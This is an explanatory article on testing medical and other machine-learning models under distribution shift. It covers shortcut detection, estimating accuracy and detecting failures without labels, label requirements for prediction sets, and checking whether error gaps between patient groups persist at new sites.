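External validation is a stronger check because the hidden covariate may relate differently to the outcome at another site. However, the well-known paper *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) suggested that developers could often use models' scores on source data to predict which would do best on external data. The researchers trained over 3,000 models and tested them on both kinds of data. The external data included satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

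The models were usually less accurate on the external data, but they ranked in nearly the same order. Miller and colleagues plotted each model's source accuracy against its external accuracy, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On many datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. For the satellite images, source accuracy explained 98% of the variation in external accuracy.

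Some researchers took this pattern as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. If many models gained accuracy on the source data from a clue that is misleading in other settings, the models that perform best on the source data should be among the worst in those settings.

But the pattern did not hold when Miller and colleagues tested models trained to detect tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

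Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied the same tumour images in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Beyond a certain point, further gains in accuracy at the source hospitals tended to come with losses at the new one. The researchers retrained the last layer of each network many times and tracked the network's accuracy during training. They also trained some versions to rely on different features from one another, which produced a wider range of scores.

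The inverse pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all the networks together, keeping only those with the same length of ordinary training. This may explain why earlier studies, which varied their networks mostly by using different designs, had missed it. The team found inverse patterns of varying strength in four of five other datasets.

### Searching for cases where better models do worse

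Even when the overall trend is positive, it may be negative for some of the cases. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) introduced CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of everyday images on which classifiers with higher source accuracy tend to do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for such sets in widely used benchmarks. ("OOD" stands for "out-of-distribution", which here means the external data.) It works as follows:

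1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the source data and measure each model's accuracy on held-out source cases.
2. Record which external cases each model classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of S external cases on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with source accuracy.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore gives each external case a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to minimise

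corr(source accuracy, weighted external accuracy) + λ(S − sum of weights)²

The second term keeps the subset close to the intended size, and λ determines how strongly. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models' source and external accuracies lie exactly on a rising line, and −1 would mean exactly on a falling line.

| Task | Models | Correlation, all external cases | Selected cases | Correlation, selected cases |
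|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality in chest X-rays | 1,800 | 0.86 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.60 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 2,980 | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 |
| Toxic online comments | 710 | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 |
| Objects in sketches | 2,804 | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 |

The chest X-ray models were trained on four public collections, and the external images came from a fifth. The correlation of −0.60 comes from the paper's main plot for this task, but a more detailed table in the appendix gives −0.46 (standard error 0.14) for the same number of images. With 50,000 images, the table gives −0.83.

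### How much does the selected subset prove?

Salaudeen and colleagues chose the cases specifically to make the correlation negative, so these results are less alarming than they look. An invented example shows how easy this can be. Model A is better than model B at the source hospital, and both classify the same 100 external X-rays. Both are right on 60, only A is right on 20, only B is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10, so A gets 80 right and B gets 70.

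If we remove 15 of the X-rays that only A classified correctly, B gets 70 of the remaining 85 right and A gets 65, so the model that was better at the source hospital is now worse. We could reverse the ranking of almost any two models this way, whether or not they use a shortcut. The example also shows how the selected subset can be so large. The models agree on 70 of the 85 X-rays, and these make the subset bigger without affecting which model does better.

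With many models, we can check whether the reversal is an accident of selection. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of their models to choose the cases and 20% to tune the method, then calculated the correlations on the remaining 20%. If the selection had only exploited random mistakes by the first group, the negative correlation should have mostly disappeared in the last group, but it did not. Models with similar designs might make similar mistakes, so the researchers also used different families of networks for choosing the cases and for the final test. For the X-rays, the effect became weaker but remained.

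They also compared the selected subsets with random subsets and with the X-rays that the models misclassified most often. With 55,000 X-rays, the correlation was 0.84 in both cases, so using fewer images does not reverse the trend, and the selected images are not simply the hardest ones. The comparison with the hardest images is less useful for small subsets, because if every model misclassifies every image, the models' accuracies don't vary and the correlation is reported as zero. On the 7,500 hardest X-rays, the correlation was −0.44, so some of the images that cause the reversal may also be difficult ones.

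The study found that new models of similar kinds also show the reversal on the selected X-rays, but it did not test new X-rays. We therefore don't know whether the hospital's next patients will include a similar group, or whether anyone could recognise it. The selected X-rays differed only modestly from the rest in the recorded variables. For example, 68% were labelled "Pleural Other", a category for less common conditions of the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% of all the external X-rays.

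Shortcuts are a plausible cause of the reversal, but differences in labelling could also produce it. The X-ray collections used different labelling guidelines, so if a model has learned the source guidelines very well, its predictions may differ from the external labels more often, even if it reads the images correctly.

A few unusual models can also distort a correlation, so the researchers checked their results with rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models. The conclusion for the X-rays stayed the same. But on 60,000 tumour images from one hospital, the ordinary correlation was −0.62 and the rank correlation was 0.28, so the negative correlation is not good evidence that better models generally do worse.

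A negative correlation is only a tendency across models. At −0.60, source accuracy explains 36% of the variation in accuracy on the selected cases, so the best model at the source could easily rank in the middle on those cases. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT news article by Jarvis, goes further than this evidence. It quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the "worst model" for 6–75% of the new data.

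The range of 6–75% also matches the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, where the negative tendency is usually weaker than in smaller ones. The article's description better fits some smaller subsets, such as one of 40,000 X-rays (56%) where the correlation was −0.97, so the best models at the source were generally among the worst there. Even that correlation doesn't measure how much worse they were. In the invented example, A does worse than B but is still right on 76% of the selected X-rays.

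In their preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues call accuracy on the line "often an artifact" of combining different kinds of cases. In the conference abstract, they write that it "can be" one, which is closer to what they showed. Still, a hospital can't assume that the model with the best external average is the best one for every kind of patient. It would also struggle to run OODSelect on its own patients, because the method needs hundreds of models and a correct label for every case.

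### Explanation maps can highlight the wrong thing

Developers can also try to inspect directly what a model uses. Some methods produce an *explanation map*, which scores each pixel by its importance to the prediction. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that distinguished horses from cars and found that a map highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, so the map seemed to have exposed a shortcut.

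Clark and colleagues used their cat and dog networks to test whether such maps show what a network has learned. They applied five popular methods to the same test images with and without the watermark. If the maps worked as intended, the watermark should have stood out much more for networks that had learned to associate it with dogs than for networks trained on balanced data.

The watermarked area stood out for all the networks, with its pixels typically receiving about twice the average importance. Its importance was even higher for networks trained without any watermarks. Across all the networks, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method. Whether the training data had linked the watermark to dogs or balanced it explained at most 3%. Yet on balanced test images, the networks trained on the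 linked data had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.89 for those trained on the balanced data.

The maps seem to respond mainly to whatever is visually prominent. They resembled the output of a simple edge-finding filter that doesn't use the network. Clark and colleagues also reversed the numerical colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values instead of low ones. The pictures stayed the same, and networks trained with the new coding were about as accurate as before. But three of the five methods now mostly gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present, instead of more.

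In a second experiment, the researchers used brightness instead of a watermark, darkening half of the animal images and lightening half of the vehicle images. Networks trained on these data had an AUC of 0.97 on similar images but only 0.64 when brightness no longer depended on the class. For four of the five methods, the measured importance of brightness again depended mainly on how bright the test image was, not on whether the network had learned to use brightness as a clue.

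Clark and colleagues tested one standard type of network and left the mapping methods at their default settings, so other combinations may work better. The maps differed slightly but consistently between networks that had learned the shortcut and those trained on balanced data. The difference was far too small for a developer to tell from a single map whether a network relies on a watermark. A map that highlights the lungs in an X-ray is also not strong evidence of a sound model, since the lungs may just be prominent in the image.

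## Can a failure be detected in the new population without labels?

When a hospital starts using a model, it has its patients' inputs immediately, but their true outcomes arrive later or cost money to obtain. Staff must wait two weeks to check a prediction of death within 14 days, and checking a pneumonia model may mean paying radiologists to read X-rays again. No method can detect failures under every kind of shift from the new inputs and the model's predictions alone. Some methods work for a particular kind of shift, but the hospital usually can't tell from the new inputs whether it has that kind.

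### Two populations with the same inputs

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved when we can work out a classifier's accuracy in a target population without labels from it. Knowing everything about the source population, including its outcomes, and exactly how common each input is in the target is not enough. To determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier, we also need assumptions about the shift that, combined with this knowledge, leave only one possible P(y|x) in the target.

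The argument for a yes-or-no outcome takes three steps:

1. If only one P(y|x) is possible, we know how likely each prediction is to be wrong. Averaging over the target inputs gives the error rate.
2. If two versions, P₁ and P₂, are both possible, they must differ for some inputs. We can build a classifier that predicts 0 wherever P₁ gives the higher probability of y = 1, and 1 wherever P₁ gives the lower one.
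3. On all of those inputs, this classifier is wrong more often under P₁ than under P₂. Its error rate therefore depends on which version is true, but our data are the same either way.

For one particular classifier, the differences between P₁ and P₂ might cancel out. The theorem rules out a method that works for every classifier.

In a simple example with invented numbers, x is either 0 or 1 and the classifier predicts that y equals x.

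| Population | Share of cases with x = 1 | Chance of y = 1 if x = 1 | Chance of y = 1 if x = 0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Target A | 50% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Target B | 50% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The inputs in A and B are identical, so the classifier makes the same predictions with the same confidence. Any method without labels must therefore give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 0.9 is off by 0.3 in B, and an estimate of 0.75 is off by 0.15 in both. More unlabelled cases would not help, and neither would knowing the prevalence, because it is 50% in all three populations.

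A hidden covariate can produce this situation. Suppose x is a blood test and y is a disease. The test is always right, except in patients who take a certain drug, for whom it is right half the time. If 20% of patients in the source population take the drug, the accuracy there is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If 80% take it in target B, the accuracy is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If nobody records who takes the drug, the two populations look the same.

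Errors in the recorded labels can have the same effect. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a "label-noise shift", in which random errors corrupt the target labels regardless of the inputs. Flipping 37.5% of the labels in target A would turn it into target B. Target B might therefore differ only in having worse records, with the model predicting as well as it did in target A.

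### Reweighting the source data

According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods that estimate performance without labels commonly assume that P(y|x) has not changed. This is covariate shift, and it makes the target accuracy calculable from source cases:

target error = average over source cases of [pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)] × [1 if the prediction is wrong, 0 if it is right]

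Here pₛ and pₜ are the source and target distributions. A source case gets more weight if cases like it are more common in the target than in the source. The formula fails if the target contains inputs that never occur in the source, because no source case can represent them.

Under label shift, P(x|y) is fixed instead, and the weight becomes pₜ(y) / pₛ(y). The target prevalence pₜ(y) is unknown, but we can often estimate it from the unlabelled inputs.

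The two formulas can give very different answers for the same data. Suppose 10% of patients at the source hospital are ill, and a model repeats the result of a test that is positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. The model is 90% accurate and flags 18% of patients, half of whom are ill. At a new hospital, it flags 50% of patients.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
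| What stays the same | Half of flagged patients are ill, and 1.2% of the others | The test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones |
| Prevalence at the new hospital | 26% | 50% |
| Estimated accuracy | 74% | 90% |

Under covariate shift, the error is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.012, or about 26%. Under label shift, the prevalence π that explains the share of positive tests satisfies 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.5, so π = 0.5. The model is wrong for 10% of each group, so the error is still 10%.

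Garg and colleagues state that the two formulas disagree for every classifier in a similar example. This claim is slightly too strong, because the last step of their proof has a sign error. The formulas agree if the classes are equally common at the source and the classifier treats them symmetrically, but in general they disagree.

The inputs can sometimes rule out an assumption about the shift. Under label shift, for instance, this model could never flag more than 90% of patients, so a higher rate would rule out label shift. But a rate of 50% is consistent with both label shift and covariate shift, and choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as whether the disease causes the inputs. If there is a hidden confounder, both assumptions may be false.

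*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that unlabelled data can also help to choose between two clues when at least one works in both populations but nobody knows which. Suppose the clues for telling dogs from cats are the animal's shape and a watermark. If some dogs in the source data lack the watermark and some cats have it, the source data alone are enough to reject it. Suppose instead that every dog in the source data has the watermark and no cat does. If the target photographs carry an unfamiliar mark, they are enough to reject the watermark, even without labels. But if the target photographs include watermarked cats and unmarked dogs, both clues look familiar and give opposite answers, so choosing between them requires a few labels.

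### Average Thresholded Confidence

Practical methods often avoid estimating weights and use the model's own confidence. The simplest takes the average confidence as the estimated accuracy, but models are often too confident on unfamiliar data. Garg and colleagues proposed Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which works as follows:

1. Measure the model's error on labelled source cases held back from training, say 10%.
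2. Give every case a confidence score, such as the highest probability that the model assigns to any class.
3. Find the threshold below which 10% of the source cases fall.
4. Apply the same threshold to the unlabelled target cases. If 25% fall below it, the estimated error is 25%.

ATC estimates the number of errors correctly even if some predictions below the threshold are right, as long as equally many above it are wrong. The third step ensures this balance in the source data, but it may not hold in the target data.

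The researchers compared ATC with four other methods on images and text, after recalibrating every model's confidence on source data. They used the true labels only to check the estimates. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Target data | ATC | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object | 0.8 | 5.8 |
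| Satellite images from later years and particular regions | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Cell images from new experiments | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Product reviews by new reviewers | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Online comments that mention particular social groups | 7.1 | 10.8 |
| Altered or new images of the same kinds of animal as in training | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| Kinds of animal absent from training | 11.4 | 23.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, ATC is two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. On the four datasets in the middle of the table, which range from satellite images to online comments, it was only 1.1 to 1.6 times as accurate. These datasets come from a benchmark of shifts that occur in real use, so they are probably a better guide to what a hospital or company could expect.

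Later comparisons are less favourable to ATC. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, tested it on 18 sets of image data and found an average gap of about 8.5 points. Their own method, FRAP, which also uses CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and captions, had a gap of 6.5. But no method was best on all the data. For handwritten digits, Garg and colleagues had found a gap of 2.4 points for one version of ATC and 14.8 for average confidence, while Li and colleagues, using a different type of network, found 10.3 and 2.0. A user without labels would not know which of these results applied to their own model. An estimate that is typically off by 6.5 points also can't reliably detect a 5-point fall in accuracy.

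ATC can work even if the model uses a shortcut. Garg and colleagues analysed a model with two inputs, one that always reveals the outcome and a misleading clue that usually agrees with it. Suppose the clue is wrong in 10% of source cases, and the model is wrong in 40% of those and right everywhere else. The source error is then 4%, so ATC sets its threshold so that 4% of source cases fall below it. They proved that the clue is wrong in all of these cases. If the clue is wrong in 50% of target cases, the true error and the share below the threshold both rise to 20%.

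This works because only the size of the group with the wrong clue has changed. If the real signs also become weaker in the target, high-confidence mistakes can outnumber low-confidence correct answers, and ATC then overestimates the accuracy. In target B, where the inputs haven't changed, ATC would estimate no loss of accuracy.

### Shift detectors and disagreement between models

A hospital may only want an alarm when something is wrong, not an estimate of accuracy. The traditional tool is a shift detector, which tests whether the distribution of the inputs, or of the model's outputs, differs between the source and the new population. One kind trains a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. If the classifier does better than chance on cases it hasn't seen, the populations differ. Such a test doesn't show whether the difference matters to the prediction.

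Disagreement-based monitoring tries to detect only the shifts that do. Many different models may fit the source data equally well. If they also agree on the new cases, the source data probably cover those cases, but if they disagree, some of them must be wrong. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M on this idea:

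1. **Train.** The last layer of the network learns a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single output. Sampling from this range simulates many alternative models.
2. **Calibrate.** The monitor draws a batch of source cases, simulates 5,000 alternatives, and records the highest share of cases on which any of them disagrees with the main model. It repeats this 1,000 times.
3. **Deploy.** It calculates the same figure for a batch of new, unlabelled cases and raises an alarm if the figure exceeds 90% of those recorded at the source.

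If nothing has changed, about one batch in ten will therefore raise a false alarm. A hospital that checked one batch a week would get about five false alarms a year. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead treats monitoring as a continuing test that limits the chance of a false alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts that were known to reduce accuracy. These are the shares of batches that raised an alarm:

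| Cases in a batch | Heart disease, new hospitals | Everyday objects, newly collected photographs | Tumour images, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With batches of 50, a classifier trained to tell source data from target data did better than D3M on heart disease, raising an alarm for 98% of batches. But it raised an alarm for only 4% of batches of the newly collected photographs, which look very much like the originals.

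These figures are probably optimistic. The researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the known failures, and reported only runs with few false alarms on source data. A hospital could also check for false alarms on source data, but it couldn't choose settings by how well they detect a failure that hasn't happened yet.

A monitor that always raised an alarm would score 100% throughout the table, so D3M also needs to be tested on changes that don't harm performance. The researchers used the records of over 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on older records lost little or no performance in later years, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other detectors. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test data. Performance fell, and every method detected the shift. This was an easy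 test because about 8% of the older group died, compared with 0.8% of the younger one. Checking the patients' ages would also have revealed the change.

D3M's guarantees assume that the same rule links inputs to outcomes in both populations, so they don't cover target B. Even if that assumption holds, D3M can miss a harmful shift when the alternative models already disagree as much on source cases as on new ones. It then detects the shift only about as often as it raises a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues show that this is less likely when the main model is more accurate.

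### False alarms and silent failures

Members of the same team later compared 15 existing detectors and a new one, CALD, on 14 shifts, some harmless and some harmful (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026, *When to Trust a PFN*). A shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. CALD briefly retrains the last part of a model to contradict its original predictions on the new cases while remaining correct on labelled source cases. It raises an alarm if this is unusually easy.

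On one income dataset, accuracy rose by 9.4 points in the new population, but 12 of the 15 existing detectors raised an alarm in every test. CALD raised none. On a bank's marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, CALD raised an alarm almost every time. The researchers count this as a false alarm, but a bank might well want to know about the drop.

Harmful shifts also went unnoticed. When accuracy on bird photographs fell by 11.6 points, three of the existing detectors raised an alarm in fewer than 30% of tests. On tumour images from a new hospital, accuracy fell by 8.9 points. CALD detected this in every test with one pre-trained model, but in only 19% of tests with another.

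The underlying difficulty is that detectors respond to changes anywhere in the inputs, while accuracy depends only on changes in certain places. If the correct answer for each input stays fixed, and M is the set of inputs that the model gets wrong, then

change in error = Pₜ(M) − Pₛ(M)

If a clinic starts to see many more patients with obvious disease, the model's inputs may change a lot while its errors become fewer. A small increase in patients from M can do real harm while barely changing the overall distribution. Without labels, nobody knows exactly which inputs belong to M. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that this kind of monitor can't perfectly distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. They also exclude concept shift and pure label shift from CALD's scope.

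An alarm is therefore a good reason to collect labels, but silence is weak evidence that the model still works.

### How many labels a useful prediction set requires

A few labelled cases can show whether a classifier has failed, even when no number of unlabelled cases could. In a random sample of 50 labelled cases, the classifier from the first example would get about 45 right in target A and about 30 right in target B, so we would rarely mistake one target for the other. More detailed guarantees require many more labels.

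One such guarantee concerns *prediction sets*, in which a model lists every plausible answer instead of just one. A hospital might want the list to include the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time, for each disease separately. Listing every disease would meet this goal without labels but would be useless. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that two target populations with identical inputs can require different lists. Any method that meets the goal in both without labels must produce unnecessarily long lists in one of them.

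An average can hide serious failures here too. In one test, the researchers set a single cut-off using labelled clip art and applied it to photographs of 65 kinds of object. The sets included the right answer 98% of the time overall, but only 19% of the time for the worst class. Setting a separate cut-off for each class, still using only the clip-art labels, raised the worst figure to 86%. Separate cut-offs made almost no difference when the researchers moved a model of human actions to another dataset, where the sets almost never included the right answer for the worst class.

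To set the cut-offs accurately with target labels, the number needed per class grows in proportion to

log K / ε²

where K is the number of classes and ε is the permitted error in each cut-off. Halving ε takes four times as many labels. The total is K times as large, because every class needs its own. This is a worst-case result for a fixed number of labels per class, so a target that closely resembles the source may need fewer.

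With 60 classes, a 90% goal and 95% confidence that every class meets it, Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total, to rule out at least one answer for every class. With 79 labels per class, its sets of answers were 4.4 times as large as those from a simpler method that uses target labels but doesn't offer the joint guarantee. With 149, they were 2.3 times as large. Rare classes require more labeling if the labels come from a random stream of patients. To find 74 cases of a disease that affects 1% of them, a hospital would have to label about 7,400 patients.

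## How can tests by group reveal unequal errors?

Once evaluators have labelled cases, they can score a model separately for women and men, for each age group, or for any other group in the records. But a gap between groups does not show what caused it. The groups may differ in a covariate that nobody has examined, and this can produce a gap even if the model never receives the patient's sex, age, race or income.

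### A sex gap that comes from chest drains

Many chest X-ray models do better for one sex than for the other. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) reports that these gaps differed strongly between two public datasets and remained after cropping out the breasts, which can obscure part of the image. This suggests that the main cause lies in the datasets rather than in anatomy.

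In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found a likely cause of the unequal errors for collapsed lung. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found that networks detect the disease much better when the X-ray shows a chest drain. Earlier researchers had labelled the drains in 972 images from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. Among patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of the men had a drain but only 14.7% of the women. Among patients with a collapsed lung, the shares were almost equal (50.5% and 50.2%).

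Suppose a network gives a false alarm on 60% of X-rays that show a drain and 10% of those that don't, whatever the patient's sex (these two rates are invented). The overall false alarm rates are then:

Men: 0.230 × 0.6 + 0.770 × 0.1 = 0.215

Women: 0.147 × 0.6 + 0.853 × 0.1 = 0.174

An evaluator who compares men and women only as whole groups will find a gap of about 4 percentage points. The gap disappears if the evaluator compares men and women with drains, and then men and women without them. As in the frailty example, the gap is the product of two differences: (0.6 − 0.1) × (0.230 − 0.147) = 0.04.

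Olesen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on real networks. They measured the AUC for each sex, first with drains at their natural frequency and then with drains equally common in both sexes. The AUCs differed significantly between the sexes in the first test (p < 0.001) but not in the second (p > 0.1), so drains probably explain much of the gap. However, the second test could have missed a small difference, and the researchers did not rule out that the patients' other illnesses contributed.

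Among patients in the NIH collection who had a collapsed lung, 49.5% of the men had a drain, compared with 42.8% of the women. In this collection, a network that relies on drains would therefore tend to miss a collapsed lung more often in women, whereas in CheXpert it would give more false alarms for men.

### Testing by recorded group

Evaluators first have to decide which error matters. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the share of missed cases across groups for most diseases. For a model that predicts "no finding", they compared false positives instead, because a false positive there means telling an ill patient that nothing is wrong.

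A good average puts only a loose limit on how badly a model can do for one group. In the worst case, every case that the model misses belongs to that group. If S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the ill patients, then

lowest possible sensitivity in the group = 1 − (1 − S)/x

In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial product for reading chest X-rays. Its sensitivity averaged 84% across 27 studies, and about 47% of the patients were women. If women also made up 47% of the ill patients, the sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that made up 14% of the ill patients, the sensitivity could be zero. The true figures are probably not this low, but the average alone can't rule that out.

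Measuring a model's sensitivity in each group directly takes many patients. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, evaluators need about 139 ill patients in each group. If 10% of patients have tuberculosis, they need about 1,400 patients of each sex. By this standard, Walston and colleagues judged that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets might be too small to compare the sexes. Comparisons between smaller groups, such as older Black women and younger white men, require even larger datasets.

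### Unequal scores from a sound model

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will usually perform differently for groups whose data differ. A gap between groups therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model is flawed, even when the test includes enough patients.

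An invented example shows why. Some patients have clear test results, which put their risk of a disease at either 10% or 90%. Others have ambiguous results, which put it at either 40% or 60%. If a model predicts these risks correctly and doctors diagnose the disease whenever the risk is above 50%, the doctors will be right for 90% of the patients with clear results and 60% of those with ambiguous ones.

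| | Clear results | Ambiguous results | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 84% |
| Group B | 20% | 80% | 66% |

No model could do better for group B with the same inputs, so a developer who insisted on equal accuracy would have to make predictions worse for group A. The gap is still a good reason to look for a test that works better for group B.

The example satisfies one common definition of fairness and violates another. *Sufficiency* requires that patients with the same predicted risk have the same actual risk, regardless of group. *Separation* requires that ill patients have the same distribution of scores in every group, and that healthy patients do too, so sensitivity and specificity must be equal across groups. The model satisfies sufficiency because all its predicted risks are correct. But if half the patients with each kind of result are at the higher risk, its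 sensitivity is 84% in group A and 66% in group B. Pfohl and colleagues show that a model that is optimal for every group always satisfies sufficiency but generally violates separation.

Equal scores can also hide unfairness if the labels are wrong. Suppose doctors diagnose only half of the ill patients in one group. A model might then match the records equally well in both groups and still miss half of the ill patients in that one. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, cite a widely used algorithm that estimated how ill patients were from their healthcare costs, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. Testing its predictions against recorded costs would not have revealed the error.

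### Finding out what explains a gap

Pfohl and colleagues recommend two checks alongside the ordinary comparison. One is a *conditional independence test* of whether the group still helps to predict the outcome once we know the inputs. Evaluators can run it by training one model with the group attribute and another without it. If the attribute improves the predictions, people with the same inputs probably have different risks depending on their group, and a model that ignores the group will be wrong for some groups.

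The researchers tried this on American census survey data. For nearly every group, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of whether people had public health insurance. It helped much less with predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. An unrecorded variable related to race, such as local rules or access to other insurance, may therefore matter more for the insurance task, but the test can't show which variable it is.

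The other check is a *weighted estimate*. Evaluators choose a variable V that might explain the gap, and they weight the whole population so that V has the same distribution as in the group. They then calculate

T = the group's score − the weighted population's score

In the invented example, V is whether a patient's results are clear or ambiguous. Weighting the population to match group B gives 20% clear results and 80% ambiguous ones, for an accuracy of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. This equals group B's accuracy, so T is zero and the mix of results explains the whole gap. If group B's accuracy were 0.60, T would be −0.06, and the mix of results would leave 0.06 of the gap unexplained.

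The right choice of V depends on how the groups differ:

- **Covariate shift between the groups.** Weighting by the inputs explains the gap.
- **Label shift between the groups.** Weighting by the outcome explains the gap, provided that the model doesn't receive the group attribute.
- **The same inputs carry different risks for a reason other than label shift.** Neither weighting is enough in general. If the model is optimal for each group, differences in its predicted risks explain the gap.

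A model can be flawed even when T is zero. Weighting by chest drains would explain the sex gap in CheXpert, but the network would still be using drains to diagnose collapsed lungs. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that a poorly trained model can pass the check if it is equally poor for everyone with the same inputs. And if the inputs nearly determine which group a patient belongs to, the weighted population will consist mostly of that same group, so T will be close to zero whatever the cause of the gap.

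### When fairness does not transfer

A model that treats groups equally in the source population may not do so elsewhere. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues used cases from 17 American sites to train a network to recognise skin conditions (*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, 2022). They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the network's top three. On new cases from the same sites, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap was 12.86 points.

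To find out what had changed, they drew a diagram of which variables cause which. They assumed that age and sex influence both the skin condition and the image, and that the condition influences the image. For each variable, they weighted the cases so that its causes had the same distribution in both countries, then tested whether the variable's own distribution still differed.

All three parts of the data had changed. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44, compared with 40 for the American patients. Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 diagnostic categories occurred at different rates than in the American data. The images differed even for patients with the same condition, age and sex. For one common type of growth in older women, for example, American cases typically included three photographs and Colombian cases five.

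Schrouff and colleagues call this a *compound shift*. Guarantees that fairness will transfer usually cover only one kind of change. If only the mix of ages changed, for instance, the model's error rates within each age group would stay the same. Here, the conditions and the photographs also changed within age groups, so no such guarantee applied.

Correcting a model's unequal errors in the source population can even widen the gap elsewhere. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on general intensive care units to predict which patients would stay for more than three days, then tested it on cardiac units. Before any correction, the largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 percentage points in both. Adjusting the predictions to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units reduced the gap there to 0.8 points but increased it to 11.4 in the cardiac units.

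The reason for admission probably influenced almost every other variable, but it was not one of the model's inputs. An adjustment that works for 60-year-olds recovering from general surgery may not work for 60-year-olds with heart disease.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, many with methods designed to reduce gaps between groups, and tested them on five other collections. In Boston, the share of enlarged hearts that ordinary models missed was about 20 percentage points higher in one age group than in another. Some models trained with these methods closed this gap with little loss in AUC.

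The researchers then compared each model's gap in Boston with its gap elsewhere, for 16 pairs of a diagnosis and a patient attribute. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so the models that were fairest in Boston were also fairest elsewhere. For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50. The correlation was negative for five of the 16 pairs and weakly positive for three, so a small gap in Boston was a reasonable guide to the gap elsewhere for only about half of them.

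One of their examples shows that error rates for two groups can diverge even when the model stays the same. A network trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no finding had almost equal false positive rates for women and men. In Boston, its false positive rate rose by about 4 percentage points for women but by only 1 for men.

More recent studies give little reason to expect that corrections will transfer reliably. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* describes a model of prolonged opioid use that researchers applied in the American veterans' health system. Retraining raised its AUC, but the model still disadvantaged Hispanic patients, patients with other severe illnesses and patients who had taken opioids before. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a review, concludes that success on an internal test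 set does not show that an improvement will persist at other institutions.

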